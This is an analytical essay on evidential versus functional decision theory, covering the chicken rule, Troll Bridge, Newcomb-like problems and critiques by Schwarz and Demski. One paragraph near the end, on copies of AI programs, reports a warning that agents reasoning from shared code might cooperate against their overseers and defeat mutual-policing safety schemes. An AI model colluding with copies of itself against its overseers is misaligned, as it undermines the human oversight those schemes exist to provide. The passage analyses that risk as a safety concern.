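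A common remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately performs any act that it assigns probability zero or has proved it won't perform. A consistent agent that follows this rule can never be certain that it will avoid an act, so it can always condition on each of its options.

### A mathematical fact behind the choice

The other way conditioning and intervening could give different results requires something upstream of F. A mathematical fact might be upstream of F, but a lesion can't be.

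In an online discussion of whether EDT ever goes wrong, one contributor tried to construct an example in which a law of physics influences both whether agents chew gum and how many planets the universe contains. The unknown mathematical fact is how common that law is under the Solomonoff prior, which gives higher probability to possible worlds that shorter programs can generate.

Suppose, for illustration, that in such a case the law has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, there are few planets and the agent's function outputs "chew" with probability 80%. If it doesn't, there are many planets and the function outputs "chew" with probability 20%. The agent values chewing at 10 and a universe with many planets at 100. Conditioning on the output makes the chance of many planets 20% if the agent chews and 80% if it refrains. Chewing is then worth 10 + 20 = 30 and refraining 80, so the evidential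 agent refrains. Intervening on the output leaves the chance of many planets at 50% either way. Chewing is then worth 10 + 50 = 60 and refraining 50, so the functional agent chews.

The contributor thinks the attempt fails because of the tickle defence. A law of physics could make agents chew gum only by shaping how they evolved, and so their values and impulses. An agent who knows her own values and how she thinks already has that evidence. If liking gum leaves her with a 20% chance of many planets, deciding whether to chew doesn't change that chance. Chewing is then worth 30 and refraining 20 under both rules.

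It is also unclear what "upstream" means for mathematical facts, which have no order in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare imagining a different output to imagining that Fermat's last theorem is false, in which case elliptic curves would have different properties too. If the graph has an arrow from F to the law's prevalence, setting F to "chew" may change the number of planets as much as conditioning on it does. FDT doesn't yet include a method for choosing the direction of that arrow.

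Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that one should evaluate an act by supposing a world in which one performs it and everything causally unaffected by the decision stays as it is. This amounts to using EDT if those unaffected facts determine the act, and CDT otherwise. His view seems to favour conditioning on the algorithm's output, because the mathematical facts about an agent's function are causally unaffected by her decision and, barring cosmic rays, settle what she does.

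In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Demski describes a more ordinary way for self-knowledge to separate the two theories. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a predictor who forecasts her choices no better than she can. Demski expects an evidential agent to learn to take both boxes, because her knowledge of her own tendencies screens off the prediction. A functional agent whose graph ties the prediction to F would still take one box. An updateless evidential agent could also take one box by using probabilities from before she knew herself so well, but she would have to decide how much of her knowledge to set aside. If the predictor is only extrapolating from past behaviour, it is debatable whether the functional agent's graph should tie the prediction to F.

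### Troll Bridge

The gum case fails because the agent can know every factor through which the law affects her choice. *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, instead uses whether the agent's own logic is consistent, which she can't establish using that logic.

A formal predecessor, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, describes a choice between two acts, without a troll. One act pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 otherwise. The other pays 5. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything.

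In the later story, an agent who follows EDT with the chicken rule wants to cross a bridge. She gives probability 1 to whatever she can prove and 0 to whatever she can refute. Crossing safely is worth 10, and not crossing is worth 0. If she crosses only because the chicken rule made her, a troll will blow up the bridge with her on it, which is worth −10.

Let S be the statement that if she crosses, the bridge blows up. She can reason as follows:

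1. Suppose that she can prove S, and that she crosses.
2. Since she can prove S, she values crossing at −10 and not crossing at 0. She can't have crossed because it looked better.
3. The chicken rule must have made her cross, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if she can prove S, S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, she can prove S.

She is now certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, so she doesn't cross. She would stay where she is however small the loss from the explosion, even if it were only a millionth of a unit.

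A functional agent can do better if her graph has no arrow from F to the consistency of arithmetic. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that her logic is inconsistent and the troll will act. Setting F to "cross" doesn't change that probability, so crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and she crosses. The two agents have the same doubts about arithmetic, but they choose differently because one conditions and the other intervenes.

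Inconsistency plays the same role here as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. An inconsistent agent can prove that she won't cross, so the chicken rule makes her cross, and the bridge blows up. *Troll Bridge* calls the case "the real smoking lesion". The tickle defence doesn't help, because a consistent agent who inspects her own reasoning still can't prove that it is consistent. The case therefore casts doubt even on the claim that EDT and FDT agree for well-informed agents.

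Experience doesn't help her either. Having her cross at random now and then, to see that the bridge holds, doesn't work because random crossing is also a bad reason, and the troll can punish it. The post reports that an agent using logical induction may cross for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. Agents that learn only from rewards, without reasoning logically, don't have this problem and can keep crossing if they start out optimistic enough.

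### Is the troll fair?

A functional decision theorist might hesitate to use this case against EDT, because the troll cares why the agent crosses. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she decides. But one can restate the case so that the troll cares only whether she crosses and whether arithmetic is consistent. If she gives probability zero only to statements she can refute, the chicken rule makes her cross only when her logic is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge in the same circumstances in both versions.

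A commenter on the post found the agent's reasoning quite sane. If she can cross only after proving that crossing is a good idea, then crossing means she has proved her own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. The post concedes something like this for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't weigh risks, but an agent that uses probabilities should be able to. The reply to the commenter compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad person would play it, without first considering what the move would do.

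Another commenter thought the agent's reasoning would be correct for an observer. Someone who knows her source code and sees her step onto the bridge should infer that her logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But while she is deciding, she should consider only what crossing would cause. This argument restates the case for intervening, and it will persuade people who already think an agent shouldn't treat her own choice as evidence.

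An agent who intervenes can still fail against some trolls. If the troll also counts a supposition that doesn't match reality as a bad reason for crossing, nearly the same proof works against her, and either she doesn't cross or the bridge blows up. Replying to a similar proposal in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that a troll that punished any difference between the value an agent assigns an act by supposing it and by conditioning on it would punish everyone who decides differently from EDT. Since EDT doesn't cross, nobody could cross safely, and not crossing would no longer be a mistake.

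Demski says that variants of FDT "often" succeed at Troll Bridge, but some would fail. The agent can prove that if she crosses, the bridge blows up, so a functional agent whose graph had an arrow for every provable implication would also stay put. The evidential version of FDT in Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote would have her condition on "cross" and fail as EDT does. If that version counts as FDT, two forms of FDT recommend different choices in Troll Bridge.

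### Counterfactuals that agree with conditioning

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says he can construct a Dutch book against any agent who expects one value from an act when she supposes she performs it and another when she conditions on performing it. He concludes that EDT gives the right numbers. Eisenstat had used Troll Bridge to argue that agents should intervene, but Demski reports that Eisenstat eventually accepted the Dutch book argument.

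The argument has its own assumptions. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, discusses an earlier argument for equating the two expectations and says that its hardest assumption to accept is "implementability". This is the assumption that an agent who randomises between acts controls which one she performs. The cosmic ray problem shows one way that control can fail.

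Demski proposes keeping the two expectations equal without calculating one from the other. Suppose an agent's expectation is 10 both when she supposes that she crosses and when she conditions on crossing, and she decides by the first. In the hypothetical where she has proved that crossing destroys the bridge, her conditional expectation falls to −10, but the expectation she decides by can stay at 10. She then crosses because crossing looks best, so the troll has no reason to blow up the bridge, and she gets 10. Step 2 of the proof no longer holds, so she can't use Löb's theorem to prove that crossing destroys the bridge. Her actual conditional expectation therefore stays at 10, equal to the expectation she decides by.

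An agent needs some reason to have matching expectations. Demski considers a permissive theory, which requires little more than that the agent's beliefs about what would happen if B were true are correct whenever B is true. She can test such beliefs by making B true. But this theory also lets her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and he thinks doing so exposes her to a Dutch book. He wants tighter constraints that bring the two kinds of expectation closer together as the agent learns, but don't make her give up crossing merely because of a proof in a hypothetical. As of 2021, he had not constructed such a theory.

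Garrabrant takes a similar position in the *MIRI/OP exchange*. He regards EDT, like Bayesianism, as the philosophically correct account, and calls CDT "an uglier thing" that gives the same answers under ideal conditions. But no real agent meets those conditions, and he thinks CDT's structure is better suited to getting the right answer when an agent has defective beliefs about itself. By that reasoning, an agent could accept that conditioning defines the right choice and still have a practical reason to intervene.

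## What does treating a choice as an algorithm's output add?

Suppose an evidential agent chooses policies without updating on what she sees, and conditions on the conclusion of her own reasoning. If Troll Bridge and the other hard cases all have solutions, and she always does what FDT recommends, then a functional agent's choices are no better than hers. Anyone who still prefers FDT must prefer it because it describes a choice as the output of a function on which other things may also depend.

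### Deciding which correlations count

An evidential agent who picks a reference class has to judge which resemblances between people matter. The functional description gives her a way to do this, which is to ask what else would be different if her decision function had a different output. She then counts only the correlations between her choice and the things that would be different.

FDT counts the correlation in Newcomb's problem because the predictor worked out what the agent's decision function would output. It doesn't count the correlation in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion would be there whatever the output. Yudkowsky and Soares used the same table of probabilities for both problems, so an agent can tell them apart only by asking where the 99% comes from. In their view, EDT takes into account too many correlations between an agent's act and her surroundings, CDT too few,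 and FDT the right ones.

An evidential agent can find the same difference in her probabilities if her records are detailed enough. Sorting people by what they want removes the link between smoking and the lesion, as in the tickle defence, but not the link between two-boxing and an empty box. But the groups quickly become small as she sorts by more facts. Ten yes-or-no facts about desires and habits of thought divide people into 1,024 groups. With records of 20,000 people, each group would have, on average, fewer than ten people per act, which is too few to estimate a 1% risk.

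A functional agent doesn't need these records if she knows how the predictor works, but FDT still has no general method for discovering what depends on a function's output. It relies on a notion of dependence that is broader than causation and less well understood, and even causation is controversial. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* cites Bertrand Russell, who wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause" because of its misleading associations.

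The evidential agent can also use what she knows about the predictor's method and about herself. If she is about to smoke because her decision theory recommends it, while most smokers in the statistics had a craving caused by the lesion, their cancer rate is poor evidence about her risk. She reaches FDT's answer by conditioning, but only after considering what caused her choice. Treating the choice as an algorithm's output draws attention to that cause.

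*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats the algorithmic view of the agent as irrelevant to an evidentialist. This is right if her act reveals her reasoning perfectly, but not if a cosmic ray or an impulse can interfere, as in the choice between $1 and $100. A footnote mentions another possible exception. Dai's updateless theory is meant to be evidential and treat the agent as an algorithm, yet it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion. On the paper's preferred classification, Dai's theory intervenes on a logical variable, which preserves the claim of irrelevance, but partly by definition.

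### Doing without commitments

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT has an advantage because its followers don't need to commit themselves to a choice in advance. Doing so takes foresight and may cost money. For example, a traveller who doesn't expect to get lost in a desert won't sign a contract with a driver she hasn't met.

This benefit comes from not updating, so updateless EDT provides it as well. The functional description adds a reason to find updateless choice natural. A function has an output for the input "box B is full" even if it never receives that input, and a predictor can respond to that output. Someone who thinks she is choosing the output has a reason to count all its consequences, including those in cases where she never sees a full box.

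The proposal to present FDT's advice as one general commitment keeps the recommendations but drops the functional description. It relies on the familiar fact that people who resolve in the evening to get up early often do, even though they don't feel like it in the morning. An evidential agent can choose the commitment she would be gladdest to learn she had made. A causal agent has more trouble with predictors who studied her before she committed, because nothing she does now can affect their predictions.

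However, the commitment covers only people who have made it. Suppose a blackmailer threatens a computer program in the first second it runs, before it can commit to anything. The functional description still applies, since the program's function had an output for that input before anyone ran it. Some people who accept FDT's advice think this works only with unusual metaphysics, such as the view that you may be an abstract computation rather than someone who is really being blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that FDT requires any particular doctrine about free will or possible worlds. They treat the situations an agent imagines as tools for calculation. That answers the charge that a functional agent holds strange beliefs, but a blackmail victim might still ask why these imagined situations should outweigh what she knows.

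### Choosing for several copies at once

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can pay $1,000 to vote and will receive $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. If the ten know that they all follow FDT, each sees that the others' votes depend on the same reasoning as her own. Voting is worth $999,000 to her and staying home is worth nothing, so she votes. An evidential voter gets the same figures, because her vote is nearly conclusive evidence that the other nine will vote. Both voters need to know that the group reasons alike, so EDT needs no more evidence than FDT.

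Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten CDT agents would stay at home unless they were already convinced that the others would vote, but with these payoffs, each agent needs to see only a 0.1% chance that the other nine all will. If she thinks each of them is 50% likely to vote, independently of the rest, that chance is 1 in 512, so voting costs her $1,000 and brings in $1,953 on average. The group fails only if its members start out almost certain that it will. Functional and evidential voters who know they reason alike succeed whatever they expected at the start.

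A similar problem can arise within one person's life. Suppose someone values getting fit, which will take a few dozen visits to the gym, at $1,000,000, and values skipping each visit at $1,000. A CDT agent who thinks today's visit won't affect later ones always skips. If nothing relevant changes from week to week, a functional agent should expect that going today means she will also go in later weeks, so she goes.

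An evidential agent can consult her own history. Suppose the plan requires 36 visits, and one in ten of her past plans succeeded when she went on the first day, while none succeeded when she skipped it. Going today is then worth at least $100,000 and skipping at most $36,000. But her past successes may have come from bursts of enthusiasm, and if she can tell that she has none today, she should disregard them. A functional agent doesn't need to sort through her history, but she must decide whether her choice next week, when she may be tired or busy, is the same choice as today's.

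Treating a choice as an algorithm's output suits computer programs better than people, because anyone can copy a program exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect AI systems to face Newcomb-like problems often. Even a new program with no record of past behaviour can, if it reasons evidentially, treat the code it shares with its copies as strong evidence that they will do what it does. Some AI safety proposals rely on several agents policing one another, but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* warns that agents that reason from their similarity might cooperate against their overseers instead. Updateless EDT is enough to foresee this danger.

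### Supposing that FDT recommends an act

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that FDT answers a different question from the one an agent faces. Someone deciding whether to pay a blackmailer wants to know what will happen if she pays and what will happen if she refuses. FDT instead has her consider what would happen if FDT recommended paying and what would happen if it recommended refusing. If FDT recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably never have threatened her, so the value FDT assigns to refusing comes mostly from situations in which she has nothing to refuse.

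Schwarz adds that the supposition covers every follower of FDT, not just the agent choosing. His example is a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure they would make him miserable, but he would prefer a miserable life to never having existed. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Say that his life is worth 10 to him without children, 4 with them, and 0 if he is never born. There is an 80% chance that his father followed FDT, and a 20% chance that his father would have had him whatever FDT recommended. If FDT recommends having children, he certainly exists, and the output is worth 4. If it recommends against, he has only a 20% chance of existing, and the output is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. FDT therefore recommends having children, although he already exists and would be better off without them. Standard EDT recommends against it, because he knows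 that he was born. An updateless evidential agent who counted never being born as an outcome could get the same figures as FDT, so the objection applies to her too.

The example also shows that choosing a function's output differs from choosing a good design for one agent. An engineer who designed only the son would design him not to have children, because his design has no effect on his father. If she designed the whole family line and counted existence as a benefit, she might design its members to have children. Choosing by FDT is like designing the whole line, which seems reasonable for a program that will run on a thousand machines but is harder to defend to a man thinking about his own life.

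It is also unclear how far the supposition should extend. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output in one problem may hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act in this problem because a different act is beneficial in another. An evidential agent also has to consider how closely her choices in different problems are connected, but she can express the answer as a probability.

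Schwarz doesn't think the advantages of cooperating require a new decision theory either, since a designer could change what agents want instead. He describes twins under arrest who each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each twin cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. Staying silent is never worse, so even a CDT agent can choose it. Likewise, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer has an ordinary reason to refuse. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise.

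### Do FDT agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT, which they call the argument from utility, is that FDT agents get more of what they want. They think supporters of any theory would be glad to hear that their daughter followed FDT. They say it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from their children in case the children believed the textbooks and did worse.

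This argument can't favour FDT over the evidential agent who always makes the same choices, because the two earn the same in fair problems, where only what agents do affects their payoffs. At most, the argument counts against standard EDT and CDT, and even that requires a way of measuring success that doesn't assume the answer.

Schwarz doubts that there is a neutral way to measure which agents do better. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, two-boxers do better among agents who see the same thing, while one-boxers do better on average across everyone who enters the experiment. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on such averages, but thinks it is more appropriate to compare theories across a wide range of problems without asking how agents came to face them. He admits he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

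Oesterheld similarly argues that people have no agreed measure of whether EDT or CDT does better, even in a single problem, and that agreeing on one is probably as hard as agreeing on a decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing does better if we judge an act by the wealth it indicates, but two-boxing does better if we judge it by the wealth it causes. Running the theories against each other in a simulated world wouldn't settle the matter, because the result would depend on how often the world contained blackmailers, predictors and fathers who followed FDT.

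Restricting the comparison to fair problems helps only if people agree on what is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that one can construct a problem to favour any rule, even "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet", by having a predictor reward those who follow it. They exclude such cases because the predictor rewards people for how they decide. But they also describe someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends on how people act, not on which theory they follow, yet only the FDT agent is bound to receive it, and they say they don't know a principled way to exclude this case. Schwarz notes that a defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff depends on what is already in box B, which the agent can't affect.

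Demski has suggested making the claim more exact by drawing a problem as a game tree for a single player. The tree shows each point at which she may have to choose, what she knows there, and the payoff at the end of each path. Her policy then fixes her expected payoff, and the tree cannot represent a punishment for following a particular theory. The best policy is well defined, and updateless theories recommend it. MacAskill objects that a person has little reason to care how well she does in possible situations that she isn't in. The tree makes the claim precise, but someone who shares his view won't find the claim persuasive.

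### An agent made of genes

Another criticism is that FDT "wins" by changing who counts as the agent. Imagine a "genetic decision theory" on which an agent is a set of genes. Identical twins in a prisoner's dilemma then count as one agent, so the theory tells them to cooperate, and they earn $1,000,000 each while CDT agents earn $1,000. Nobody would take this as evidence that people are their genes. The good result follows from the assumption that both twins will act alike, and the criticism is that FDT gets its good results from a similar assumption about algorithms. On this view, comparing the winnings of FDT and CDT is like comparing two utilitarians whose advice differs only because they disagree about which animals are conscious, not because they disagree about ethics.

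The natural reply is that the genetic theory is often wrong, because genetically identical people can reason differently. A twin who cooperated on genetic grounds with a sister who followed CDT would get nothing, while the sister would get $1,001,000. Two perfect copies of a program, however, do act alike when given the same inputs. The critic accepts that one conception of an agent can be more accurate than another, but says people should argue about accuracy directly instead of citing winnings.

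This seems right. The functional description is useful if shared reasoning predicts who will choose alike better than shared genes, nationality or upbringing do. An evidential agent can accept that it does and adjust her probabilities accordingly, without having to believe that she and her twin are the same agent.

### Would its followers keep it?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an agent who follows a correct decision theory wouldn't choose to replace it. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent who could rewrite herself today would become someone who takes one box if the predictor studies her after the change, but both boxes if it studied her before. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some defenders of CDT accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

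An FDT agent doesn't want to switch to CDT, even when she is holding a blackmail letter. If her decision function switched to CDT whenever she received such a letter, blackmailers would foresee this and write to her more often. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in this way in fair problems.

Standard EDT fails the test, because an evidential agent would want to bind herself before seeing the transparent boxes. If she rewrote herself today, her successor would choose policies without using observations made after the rewrite, but would still use earlier ones. It would therefore still refuse to pay a mugger whose coin she had already seen land tails. Updateless EDT passes wherever it recommends the same policies as FDT. Demski gives this argument some weight, since followers of CDT and EDT would often choose, by their own standards, to become FDT agents,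 while FDT agents would stay as they are. But passing the test doesn't make a theory correct. An agent who always chose the alphabetically first option would also pass if the options were "keep my theory" and "replace my theory".

### Can rules that always agree differ in worth?

If two rules always recommend the same act, one might prefer the rule with fewer assumptions. Ahmed uses this reasoning to argue that EDT is better than CDT, because EDT ignores causation and its recommendations are at least as good. By the same reasoning, subjunctive dependence would be an unnecessary addition to EDT.

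Treating a choice as an algorithm's output may add something for people who want an explanation. On this description, one-boxing is evidence of a full box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor modelled the reasoning that leads to the choice. If a new predictor takes over and goes only by eye colour, a person who understands this can see that the old records no longer apply. An evidential agent can see it too, provided that she has beliefs about why the records came out as they did. She can include the functional explanation among those beliefs and still choose by conditioning.

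FDT also requires an agent to think of herself as controlling a mathematical function, which critics may call a delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same difficulty in a deterministic world, where only one of the acts an agent considers is actually possible. That makes FDT no worse than CDT on this point, but still worse than EDT, which doesn't require an agent to think she controls anything except what she does.

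Even if EDT and FDT always recommend the same acts, one may be easier to use than the other in a given situation. In chess, a table can list the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. A program can find the same moves by searching, but searching also works for positions that aren't in the table. Someone with good records and little idea of what produced them will find EDT easier to apply. But a person who meets a copy of herself for the first time has no records to use, and may do better to follow FDT and consider what else depends on her reasoning.

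*Decision Theory Anti-realism* separates several questions that people may mean when they ask which decision theory is better. One is whether agents whose programming inclines them to adopt a theory do better than others. Another is whether programmers who build a theory into their agents produce more successful ones. Even two theories that agree in principle may get different answers to these questions, because real agents have imperfect information. EDT and FDT can agree only if the evidential agent has the right probabilities and the functional agent has the right graph.

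An evidential program with accurate but coarse records will take one box in Newcomb's problem, because almost any sample of past players shows that one-boxers do better. In the smoking lesion problem, the same kind of records will lead it to refrain from smoking, at a cost of $1,000. A functional program with a correct graph avoids that mistake. But if its graph lacks the arrow from its function to the prediction, it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and its expected payoff will be $11,000 instead of $990,000. More records won't help unless it can use them to correct the graph.
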